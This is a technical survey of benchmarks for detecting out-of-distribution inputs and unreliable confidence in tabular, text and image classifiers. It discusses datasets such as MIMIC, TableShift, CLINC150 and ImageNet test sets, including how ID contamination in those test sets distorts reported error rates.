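Researchers still use small UCI tables in 2026. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use Wine Quality and three others to study whether uncertainty predicts unreliable explanations. They label a wine "low" if tasters scored it 5 or less and "high" if they scored it 6 or more, so many rows lie close to the boundary. Their smallest table, Ecoli, has only 51 test rows, so one row changes the accuracy by about two percentage points.

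Mikriukov and colleagues split each table at random, so the test rows come from the same source as the training rows. To imitate a shift, they add noise, delete values or shuffle the values of some columns between rows. Shuffling keeps every value within its usual range but changes which values occur together, so a sweet wine may end up with the density of a dry one. Ovadia and colleagues similarly randomise entries in Criteo, a table of advertisement clicks.

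The hospital tables need more preparation. Ulmer and colleagues took 14 variables found in both collections, such as heart rate and blood glucose, and computed six statistics for each over seven stretches of the stay, giving 14 × 6 × 7 = 588 features. About 13% of the MIMIC-III patients died, so a program that always predicted survival would be right for about 87% of them. Ulmer and colleagues therefore measure how well a model predicts death by its mortality AUROC, the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. The detection AUROC is separate and compares known with unknown rows.

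### Four ways to make an unknown row

| Method | Example | What a high detection score would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply one feature | Heart rate × 100 | The detector notices gross recording errors, which a simple range check could also catch |
| Hold out a class | Train on six forest types and test on the seventh | The detector notices a class that was missing from training |
| Hold out a group | Train without emergency patients | The detector notices an unfamiliar population, whether or not the predictions about it are wrong |
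| Use another hospital or year | Train on MIMIC and test on eICU | The detector notices a change of source, which may include a change in how staff record data |

Only holding out a class produces semantic shift, and this requires a table with at least three classes, because removing one of two leaves nothing to classify. Ulmer and colleagues add that a new class is very unlikely to appear in a clinical yes-or-no task, such as predicting whether a patient will die in hospital. Researchers who work with hospital tables therefore use the other three methods and call the resulting rows OOD, although these rows still belong to one of the trained classes. This wider meaning of OOD includes covariate shift. Because every row still has a correct answer, a tester can check whether the predictions were worse for the "unknown" patients.

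### Multiplying one feature

Ulmer and colleagues picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test row, and checked whether uncertainty separated the altered rows from the originals. They repeated this with 100 different features for each factor. For most methods, the detection AUROC fell to well below chance as the factor grew, even though a larger change should be easier to detect.

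*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the test with 24 detectors on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of MIMIC. The table shows the detection AUROC on eICU. The plain network is a stack of fully connected layers, and the ResNet adds shortcuts between layers. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each row instead of classifying it, and a large reconstruction error marks the row as unfamiliar.

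| Factor | MSP, plain network | MSP, transformer | Mahalanobis, ResNet | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5% | 50.9% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| 100 | 27.1% | 55.8% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 71.3% | 91.3% | 90.0% |

An AUROC of 14.2% means that in about 86% of pairs, the plain network was more confident about the corrupted row than the real one. Reversing the score would not work in general, because it would then fail with the transformer. Even a perfect detector might not reach 100% on this test, because a value of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

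### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

The plain network and the ResNet are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider an invented network with two such units and a single feature $x$, a blood value measured in standard deviations from the average. The network subtracts the logit for "low risk" from the logit for "high risk" and gets

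$$d(x) = -1 + 2\max(0,\,x) - 1.5\max(0,\,x-1)$$

With two classes, softmax turns this difference into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ for "high risk". Nearly all training patients have values between −3 and 3.

| $x$ | $d(x)$ | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | −1 | Low risk | 73.1% |
| −2 | −1 | Low risk | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Undecided | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | High risk | 81.8% |
| 20 | 10.5 | High risk | 99.997% |
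| 200 | 100.5 | High risk | Over 99.999999% |

The function bends at 0 and 1, where the two units switch on, and is straight everywhere else. Above 1, $d$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $x$. This slope fits the patients with values up to 3, but it continues unchanged to 200, where there were no training patients to fit. Multiplying a value of 2 by 100 therefore turns a moderately confident prediction into a practically certain one. Below 0, both units are off, so the confidence stays at 73.1% however extreme the value is.

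A real network has many more units and features, but the number of bends is still finite. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that if one feature grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the input eventually stays in a region where every logit is a straight-line function. Under mild conditions, the probabilities then settle at fixed values. They cite an earlier proof by Matthias Hein and colleagues that scaling up all the features together drives the probability of a single class to 100%. In Ulmer and Cinà's result, the final confidence need not be close to 100%, as the lower end of the example shows, but it no longer depends on how far the input is from the training data.

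Averaging several networks does not remove the problem. If five networks all extrapolate towards "high risk", their predictions for an absurd value are nearly identical. If three extrapolate towards "high risk" and two towards "low risk", the average settles near 60% high risk and 40% low risk, whether the value is 200 or 2,000. Ulmer and Cinà's proof covers ensembles and variational methods, and applies to both the disagreement between networks and the total entropy.

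Two such methods did comparatively well in the 2020 scaling test. One was an ensemble whose training pulls each network towards a different random point, which may keep the networks from extrapolating in the same way. The other used variational inference, but its AUROC for predicting mortality on MIMIC-III was only 63%, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty came from underfitting, so its detection score doesn't justify using it.

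Distance-based scores improve as the factor grows because the row moves further from the training data. The transformer also avoids the worst failures. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues mapped its confidence on an artificial two-feature problem, confidence still rose with distance in some directions.

### Holding out a patient group

For their second test, Ulmer and colleagues worked with medical professionals to choose patient groups that a hospital might encounter for the first time. They separated patients by sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis, removed one group at a time from the training data, and used it as the unknown set. They also tested newborns, since the training data included only adults. The methods could detect newborns, but all of them, including those that model the data directly, failed on every other group.

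How much it matters if a detector misses an unfamiliar group depends on how good the predictions for that group are. When emergency patients were held out, an ordinary network predicted their mortality with an AUROC of 74%, compared with 85% on the general test set. Its uncertainty hardly distinguished them from known patients, so a hospital would have received worse predictions without a warning. When elective patients were held out instead, the mortality AUROC for them was 88%. A detector that flagged all of them would have scored perfectly on the benchmark but discarded some of the best predictions.

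Azizmalayeri and colleagues got similarly weak results with newer methods. The table gives their detection AUROC for held-out groups and for a change of source.

| Known patients | Unknown patients | MSP, plain network | MSP, transformer | Mahalanobis, ResNet | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, over 70 | Younger | 46.3% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnicities | 47.1% | 48.4% | 58.4% | 55.1% |
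| MIMIC-IV, heart surgery unit | Other first care units | 66.0% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 51.2% | 74.3% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 13.4% | 66.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

In the first row, a 71-year-old patient counts as known and a 69-year-old as unknown, although their records may be nearly the same. No detector can separate groups that overlap this much, so a score near 50% does not prove that a detector is bad. The heart surgery unit treats a more distinct set of patients, and most methods are better at detecting them.

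### Using another hospital

Results are much better in the last two rows of the table, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting such distant data is almost solved. But success depends on the method. MSP on the plain network is at chance in one direction and far below chance in the other. Flow, which learns the probability of each combination of values, reached 100.0% with eICU as the known set and 87.4% with MIMIC-IV as the known set, but only 31.8% on the care units.

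A near-perfect score is also weaker evidence of a useful detector than it seems. Ulmer and colleagues had already found that MIMIC-III and eICU are almost completely separate when plotted together. Their features include the number of measurements taken, so a detector could recognise a hospital by how often its staff record blood pressure. Networks trained on either collection still predicted mortality in the other with an AUROC of 87%, so a detector that rejected every patient from the new source would have withheld mostly useful predictions.

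### TableShift

The examples of elective and eICU patients show why a benchmark should record whether a shift harms a classifier's performance. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) does this for 15 yes-or-no tasks with fixed splits. In each task, the held-out rows differ from the training rows in one stated respect. The last column shows how much the accuracy of a well-tuned tree-based model drops on the held-out rows.

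| Prediction | Held-out rows differ in | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| A home equity loan is repaid | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| A person has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| An intensive care patient dies | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| A child has a high blood lead level | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| A person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
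| A person voted | Region | 2.6 |
| A person's income is at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. Models that were more accurate on known rows were generally also more accurate on held-out rows, but no method removed the gap between the two accuracies. Methods designed for robustness narrowed it mainly by doing worse on the known rows. The gap was larger where the share of positive cases changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7.

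These experiments measure accuracy, not uncertainty. However, TableShift provides realistic shifts that are known to cause errors, so a tester can use them to check whether confidence falls along with accuracy. It cannot show whether a detector raises false alarms on harmless shifts, because Gardner and colleagues only accepted tasks on which strong models had a clear gap in accuracy between the original and shifted data.

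### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. It takes the labelled training rows, called the context, and the new rows as input, and makes predictions without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks, although two of the models were too slow for the voting data. They report that AUROC fell by 0.3 to 6.0 points under shift. Blood lead had the largest drop, whereas Gardner and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy for the loans. One likely reason is that the share of repaid loans changes between the two sets, which affects accuracy directly but not AUROC.

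*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detector can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. It uses batches of 128 rows from 14 datasets and counts a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than about 4.8 points. Accuracy rises by 9.4 points on the shifted version of Adult and falls by 83.5 points on that of Covertype. Nine of the 15 existing detectors, including MSP, flagged nearly every batch from both datasets, so they would have looked almost perfect if tested on Covertype alone.

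Nguyen and colleagues' own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its earlier predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a set of known rows. The model can do both if the new rows are unfamiliar, but the goals conflict if the new rows resemble the known ones. CALD raised an alarm on Covertype but not on Adult. It also raised false alarms on at least 98% of batches from Bank Marketing, a UCI table on which accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the limit. In the main comparison, they used known shifted data to choose a setting for CALD, which favours CALD, although they report similar average results with a fixed setting.

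### New entities and unknown classes

In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) return to taking unknown rows from unseen classes. Many tables contain several rows about the same entity, such as a seller, a student or a patient. Wu and colleagues require the detector to accept new entities if their class is known, whereas Ulmer and colleagues treated a new group of patients as rows to flag. For example, an online marketplace that sorts listings into product categories should accept a new seller's listing in a known category, and reject a listing in a category the model has never seen.

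NEO-Tab is a benchmark of 14 tables in which all test rows come from new entities or later periods. The unknown class is the smallest class with at least 30 rows. A comparison split keeps the same unknown rows but draws the known test rows at random, so that the same entities appear in the context. On six of the tables, the random split raised the AUROC of all eight detectors tested, by 5 to 16 points.

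One table, which records phases of hand gestures, shows the cause. The foundation model TabPFN had a median confidence of 98% on known classes from familiar entities, 76% on the unknown class, and 51% on known classes from new entities. It was therefore less confident on the new-entity rows, which it should have accepted, than on the unknown class, which it should have rejected. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which confidence depends on how close a row is to the context and returns to a default far from it. ReLU networks do the opposite. TabPFN does not always fit the simplified model either, since its confidence rises with distance on three tables, including Covertype.

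Context-calibrated detection (CCD) creates its own new entities by removing a group of entities from the context and scoring their rows using the remaining context. It repeats this for the other groups to get a reference for how rows from a new entity with a known class normally score. CCD then compares each test row with this reference, using three distances and the model's confidence. It gives less weight to distances that are very sensitive to new entities, and more weight to confidence if confidence often stays above 90% when an entity is missing from the context.

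| Detector, with TabPFN | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new entities |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.6% | 56.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis on TabPFN's features | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| CCD | 86.5% | 81.8% |

With the random split, the Mahalanobis score performs almost as well as CCD, but it is eight points behind on new entities. CCD had the best average of 17 detectors, but it scored 48.8% on its worst table, which is no better than chance. Results also depend heavily on which class is held out. CCD's average fell to 68.9% when Wu and colleagues held out the second-smallest class instead of the smallest.

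On Covertype, MSP scored below 24% in this test, although it flagged every shifted batch of the same table in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. That experiment tested whether a method could detect a change in a batch, while this one tested whether it could detect that a single row belongs to a missing class.

### Outlier detection benchmarks

Many of the same tables appear in benchmarks for outlier detection, which involve no classifier. In the usual setting, as *FoMo X* (2026) describes it, a detector learns from unlabelled, mostly normal rows and then gives each new row an outlier score. The autoencoder above works this way. A hospital could use such a detector to screen patient records before they reach a classifier, but the outlier score does not show whether the classifier's own confidence is informative.

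The standard collection, ADBench, has 57 datasets. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue that ADBench's outliers mostly resemble random noise and stand out in many columns at once, which would explain why a simple nearest-neighbour method rivals much newer ones. They also call its Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset trivial because most methods exceed 90% AUROC on it. Their replacement has 2,446 datasets, including 856 they made from classification tables by relabelling classes as normal or outlying.

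This reuse can change whether a row should count as unfamiliar. In the outlier version of Breast Cancer Wisconsin, benign samples count as normal and a detector should flag a malignant one as unfamiliar. But a classifier trained on the same table has seen both classes, so it should classify a typical malignant sample with high confidence.

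## Which text datasets are used, and what counts as an unknown text?

A text classifier accepts any string of words, whereas a classifier for tables needs data with matching columns. Testers can therefore train a text classifier on film reviews and then give it headlines, image captions or French text. Such texts differ from the reviews in topic, source, length and purpose at once, so a high detection score does not show which difference the detector responded to.

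### The standard datasets and their pairings

The average lengths below come from Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*.

| Dataset | What a text is | Classes | Texts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Post to an online discussion group | 20 topics | About 18,000 | 219 to 407 words, depending on topic |
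| News Category | Headline from HuffPost | 42 news sections | About 210,000 | 10 words |
| CLINC150 | Request to a digital assistant | 150 intents, plus out-of-scope queries | 23,700 | Short |
| Banking77 | Question from a bank customer | 77 intents | 13,083 | Short |
| StackOverflow | Programming question | 20 topics | 20,000 | Short |
| SST-2 | Sentence from a film review | Positive, negative | Almost 70,000 | 10 words |
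| IMDB | Whole film review | Positive, negative | 50,000 | 231 words |
| Yelp | Review of a restaurant or other business | Positive, negative | Almost 600,000 | 133 words |

Many papers take the unknown texts from a different task. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train classifiers on SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups or a set of trivia-style questions. Their unknown texts include image captions, sentences from translation datasets, and pairs of sentences for testing whether one follows from the other. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, leave out texts from other tasks because people usually know what a system is for and seldom give it such input.

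Unknown texts can also come from classes withheld from a single dataset, but papers choose these classes differently. Arora and colleagues train on the five largest News Category classes and treat the other 36 as unknown. Baran and colleagues first merge similar classes, which leaves 17, then train on the seven most common. Two scores for "new classes in News Category" may therefore come from different tests.

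### CLINC150 and its out-of-scope queries

An intent is the action a user wants, such as transferring money. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built CLINC150 because existing collections had no requests outside the list of intents. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten domains. The dataset also has 1,200 out-of-scope queries, which match none of the intents, such as a question about how the user's sports teams are doing. Some of these were mistakes by workers trying to write requests for the intents, and others were answers to prompts based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so the team had to check them by hand.

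Larson and colleagues kept all in-scope requests by one worker on the same side of the split, so a classifier could not benefit from a familiar writing style. They further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on these requests, and it classified 96.9% of the in-scope ones correctly. It flagged only 40.3% of the out-of-scope requests when they trained it with "out of scope" as an extra class, using 100 examples, and 52.3% when they used a threshold on its confidence instead.

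The name CLINC150 now refers to several different tests. According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier papers on grouping texts discarded the out-of-scope queries. In *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) put all 1,200 of these queries into the test set and also withhold some of the 150 intents.

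The difficulty of the out-of-scope queries depends on which topics the assistant handles. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found that four were about banking and none were about credit cards. Most of these queries are therefore far-OOD for an assistant that handles only banking. They made a harder test by withholding five of the 15 banking intents, chosen to resemble those that remained. In this test, a question about when a bill is due counts as unknown even though a question about the amount is known.

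RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on five examples per known intent and flagged 97.0% of the ordinary out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of the related ones. Precision, the share of flagged queries that really were unknown, fell from 92.9% to 78.6%. Precision fell because the test sets differ in size, with 1,000 ordinary queries and 350 related ones. The figures imply that RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 75 of the 500 known queries in both tests.

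### A restaurant review for a film classifier

SST-2, IMDB and Yelp have the same two classes, yet many papers train on one and count another as unknown. When Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa on IMDB, it classified 95.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, 0.1 percentage points less than on IMDB. A perfect detector would have rejected all of these correctly classified Yelp reviews. Whether a Yelp review should count as unknown therefore depends on what the system is for. A studio that counts opinions of its films would want restaurant reviews removed, but someone who only needs to know whether a review is favourable would not.

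These reviews can also test calibration and failure detection, as can ordinary known texts. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration and abstention on six text classification tasks. It uses only known texts, so its results do not show how a model reacts to a new class.

### Semantic and background shift

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features $s$, which depend on the label (like the word "beautifully" in a positive review), and background features $b$, which do not (like the words "movie" and "book"). Semantic shift changes $s$, usually because a new class appears, while background shift, the text version of covariate shift, changes $b$.

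From this they derive which detectors should notice which change. If the two parts are independent and $b$ does not depend on the class $y$, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(b)\,p(s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The factor $p(b)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on the background. The probability of the text, $p(x) = p(s)\,p(b)$, falls if either part becomes unusual.

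To estimate that probability, they trained the language model GPT-2 on the known texts and used it to predict each word from the words before it. For a text of $T$ words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), the density score is

$$S(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

The score is the geometric mean of the word probabilities. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.18. If an unexpected word with a probability of 0.001 replaces the last one, the score falls to 0.06.

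Arora and colleagues ran two controlled experiments that varied background shift and semantic shift separately. For background shift, they appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia text for the known sentences and online comments for the unknown ones. This left the opinion about the film intact in both groups. The density score separated the groups better as the added text became longer, while MSP changed much less. For semantic shift, they started with 40 known classes in News Category and moved them to the unknown side ten at a time. MSP improved more than the density score as this shift grew.

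They found the same reversal in most real pairings. The word-count detector in the table is a simple model trained on examples of both the known and the unknown texts. Its input records which words occur but not their order.

| Known | Unknown | Density AUROC | MSP AUROC | Word-count AUROC | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Category, 5 classes | Other 36 classes | 60.2% | 78.9% | 72.0% | No valid label |
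| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 100.0% | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 99.8% | +0.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 100.0% | −0.1 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 99.8% | −22.6 |

SNLI and RTE both contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether one follows from the other. The SNLI classifier is much less accurate on RTE, so a warning would be useful. But the SST-2 classifier is slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test set, and the density score would reject nearly every Yelp review. MSP scores only 57.5% on the benchmark, but confidence should stay high when the answers stay correct.

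The density score did best on 11 of the 12 background pairings, but it fails on repetitive text. Its AUROC was 19.6% when the test texts ended a sentence with the same short phrase five times in a row. Each repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so the altered texts scored as more familiar than the originals.

### The 2023 benchmark of classical methods

Baran and colleagues compared eight detectors on RoBERTa, training each classifier five times. They tested MSP, energy, nearest neighbour, ViM and four methods that adjust or inspect the network's last layers. ReAct caps unusually large feature values. DICE keeps only the most important weights. GradNorm uses the gradient to measure how strongly an input would change the weights. KL-Matching compares the predicted probabilities with those typical of each class.

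For semantic shift, they used three groups of topics from 20 Newsgroups (which Ovadia and colleagues also used): computers, sports and politics. They trained on one group at a time and treated each of the others as unknown, which gives six pairings. For background shift, they paired the three sentiment datasets in the same way, which gives another six. They also tested on new classes from News Category and on nonsense headlines, made by drawing random words from all the headlines in a known class. The newsgroup and sentiment columns below are each averages over six pairings.

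| Method | New news classes | Newsgroups | Sentiment | Nonsense headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2% | 93.0% | 81.9% | 59.0% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 95.7% | 81.3% | 60.1% |
| ReAct | 77.5% | 95.6% | 81.7% | 60.0% |
| GradNorm | 77.2% | 95.2% | 72.2% | 60.5% |
| KL-Matching | 62.9% | 78.2% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| DICE | 58.2% | 53.3% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.1% | 96.6% | 92.3% | 67.6% |
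| ViM | 79.9% | 98.1% | 91.2% | 60.7% |

Energy, ReAct and GradNorm improve on MSP for newsgroups but not for sentiment. The two methods that compare features with the training data score highest in both columns, as the theory suggests for background shift. Results also depend on which dataset is known. ViM reaches 98.4% when IMDB is known and Yelp is unknown, but 88.6% when they are swapped.

All methods except DICE are worse at detecting new classes of news headlines than new newsgroup topics. DICE does poorly on both. Headlines from one website share a style and much of their vocabulary, whereas posts about computers and posts about politics have few specialist words in common.

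### Succeeding without reading the content

Suppose a classifier knows only newsgroup posts about computers, and a tester uses image captions as unknown texts. Two invented examples might be:

- Known: "Subject: Re: modem keeps dropping. Karen wrote that hers cuts out every ten minutes. Mine did too, until I replaced the cable."
- Unknown: "A boy in a red shirt kicks a ball."

Three simple rules can each separate the two texts without any understanding of them. The first accepts any text with a subject line, the second accepts any text longer than 15 words, and the third looks for the words "modem" and "cable". The first rule would also accept a post with the subject "Re: sore knee after running", and so would the second if the post were long enough.

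The word-count detector scores at least 99.8% on the sentiment pairings, so vocabulary alone is enough for those. On new news classes it scores only 72.0%, less than MSP. The nonsense headlines use familiar vocabulary but have no meaning. The best method barely detected them, so these detectors depend heavily on which words occur.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that text length also matters. Detectors usually represent a text by one vector from the network's last layer, but Chen's team averaged the vectors of all words in all layers. A simple classifier could predict a sentence's length category 91.3% of the time from this average, compared with 48.6% from the usual vector. With SST-2 as the known set, using the average raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on IMDB from 69.9% to 97.6%. On unseen news classes, the AUROC rose only from 83.4% to 83.8%. The average also preserves more grammatical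 information, so length may not explain the whole gain.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used RoBERTa without training it on the known classes. With 20 Newsgroups as the known dataset and unknown texts from each of seven other collections, its nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of at least 98.8%. Training the model on the 20 topics lowered the AUROC to between 92.2% and 97.3%. When the unknown texts were instead classes withheld from News Category, the trained model did better, at 92.5% compared with 81.6% for the untrained one. A detector can therefore succeed on the usual cross-task pairings without learning what the known classes are.

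### Results with large language models

Those pairings stopped separating the better methods once researchers tested larger models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested four sizes of Meta's language model LLaMA without further training. In the CLINC150 test, half of the 15 travel intents are unknown. The cosine score measures the angle between the feature vectors of a new text and known texts.

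| Parameters | 20 Newsgroups, other tasks unknown: cosine AUROC | Same test: MSP AUROC | CLINC150 travel: cosine AUROC | CLINC150 travel: cosine FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 99.8% | 44.1% | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 billion | 99.3% | 62.2% | 92.2% | 73.0% |
| 30 billion | 99.5% | 53.3% | 92.8% | 52.3% |
| 65 billion | 99.9% | 61.6% | 97.6% | 7.6% |

The four models' cosine scores are indistinguishable on the cross-task test but differ greatly on the travel intents. The cross-task test still shows a difference between cosine and MSP, but MSP is at a disadvantage there because it uses the probability of the first part of each class name, and the models had not learned to answer with those names.

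Newer comparisons of smaller models show that CLINC150 can also be too easy. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) tests eight methods with 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes known. It reports F1, calculated as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the share of unknown texts that the method flags. With 25% of the classes known, six of the eight methods score between 90.8% and 95.0% on CLINC150. On StackOverflow, the same six score between 15.3% and 94.5%, and the lowest-scoring of them ranks second on CLINC150.

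F1 also depends on the share of test texts that are unknown. With a quarter of the classes known, a program that flagged every text as unknown would have about 75% precision and 100% recall, giving an F1 of about 86%. With three quarters known, its F1 would be about 40%. A fall in F1 between these settings therefore does not by itself mean that detection became harder.

Large language models can also do the whole task from instructions. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the names of the 150 CLINC150 intents and the option to answer "out of scope". The model received no training examples, although it may have seen the public dataset in pretraining. It flagged 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa trained on the dataset. It was less accurate on known requests, at 89.2%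 compared with RoBERTa's 96.0%.

Claude's lead comes partly from flagging more queries as unknown. The published F1 scores of 85.0% for Claude and 73.0% for RoBERTa imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 160 of the 4,500 known queries and RoBERTa only about 10. A more cautious threshold for RoBERTa would have caught more unknown queries but also raised more false alarms. Claude returned labels without confidence scores, so its AUROC can't be calculated, and the test can't show which model better separates known from unknown queries.

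*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) combines BERT with several large language models. Every language model in the study detected out-of-scope requests better when it had fewer known intents to choose from.

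## How many of the "unknown" test images show known classes?

The longer the list of known classes, the harder it is to collect inputs that belong to none of them. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K include hay, plates, poles and seashores, which appear in photographs of many other things. A test set has ID contamination if it is meant to hold only unknown classes but also shows known ones. A detector then loses points for correctly accepting the contaminated images.

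### The 2023 audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how often known classes appear in the test sets that researchers pair with ImageNet-1K. They checked about 400 random images from each set for objects from the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Where its images come from | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
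| Places (ImageNet version) | 50 kinds of scene from Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from an older edition of ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface | 25.6% |
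| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, chosen by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. The order of sets with similar rates is therefore uncertain, but the gap between Places and the iNaturalist plants is far too large to be due to chance.

### Categorical and incidental contamination

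Contamination is categorical when a whole test class falls under a known class. For example, Places has the class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom". The 50 Places categories were chosen because they were thought to be missing from ImageNet, so comparing lists of class names is not a reliable check.

Automatic filtering also fails for sets taken from ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-21K's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree, with broad terms above narrow ones. A program can remove every known class and everything above and below it in the tree. But "police dog" is neither above nor below any breed of dog, and most of its pictures show German shepherds, a known class.

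Contamination is incidental when the labelled subject is unknown but the picture also shows a known object. For example, a photograph labelled "sky" may contain a plane, a picture of a table knife may also show a plate, and the stripes in a "striped" texture may belong to a zebra. The labels don't mention these objects, so someone has to look at every picture to find them. Earlier researchers had removed four classes from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because they matched ImageNet classes. The audit found that this version was still 20.0% contaminated.

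### Why a stronger classifier loses points

One test image shows a flying fox, a large bat that ImageNet does not include, with oranges in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues scored the image by MSP with a vision transformer and the weaker ResNet-50. Both networks accepted 95% of known images at a confidence threshold of 38%.

The transformer recognised the oranges with a confidence above 38%, which counted as a false positive. ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey with a confidence below 38%. This counted as a correct rejection, so ResNet-50 scored better than the transformer despite its wrong answer. The same thing happened with a photograph of an empty desert road, where only the transformer recognised a pole at the roadside.

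This problem grows as classifiers improve. A network that fails to detect a half-hidden object from a known class gets credit for rejecting the image, and a later network that detects the object will score worse on that image.

### How much contamination adds to the error rate

Suppose a share $p$ of the test images show known classes. The detector accepts a share $a$ of these and a share $f$ of the truly unknown images. The test then reports

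$$\text{measured FPR@95} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

although $f$ is the number it is supposed to measure. At the usual threshold, the detector accepts 95% of ordinary known images. If it accepts contaminated images equally often, then $a = 0.95$ and

$$\text{measured FPR@95} = 0.95\,p + (1-p)\,f$$

A perfect detector would reject every unknown image, so $f = 0$. On Species, where $p = 0.57$, its measured FPR@95 would still be 0.95 × 0.57, or about 54%. It would be about 57% on Places and 40% on SSB-hard.

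The assumption that $a = 0.95$ can be checked because Bitterwolf and colleagues scored the same samples before and after removing the contaminated and unclear images. The next table uses their results for a vision transformer. The "predicted" column is calculated from the formula, with the score after removal as $f$.

| Test set and score | Predicted before cleaning | Measured before cleaning | Measured after cleaning |
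|---|---|---|---|
| Species, MSP | 71.7% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species, Mahalanobis | 61.2% | 49.5% | 16.3% |
| Places, MSP | 72.7% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places, Mahalanobis | 69.5% | 58.3% | 32.0% |

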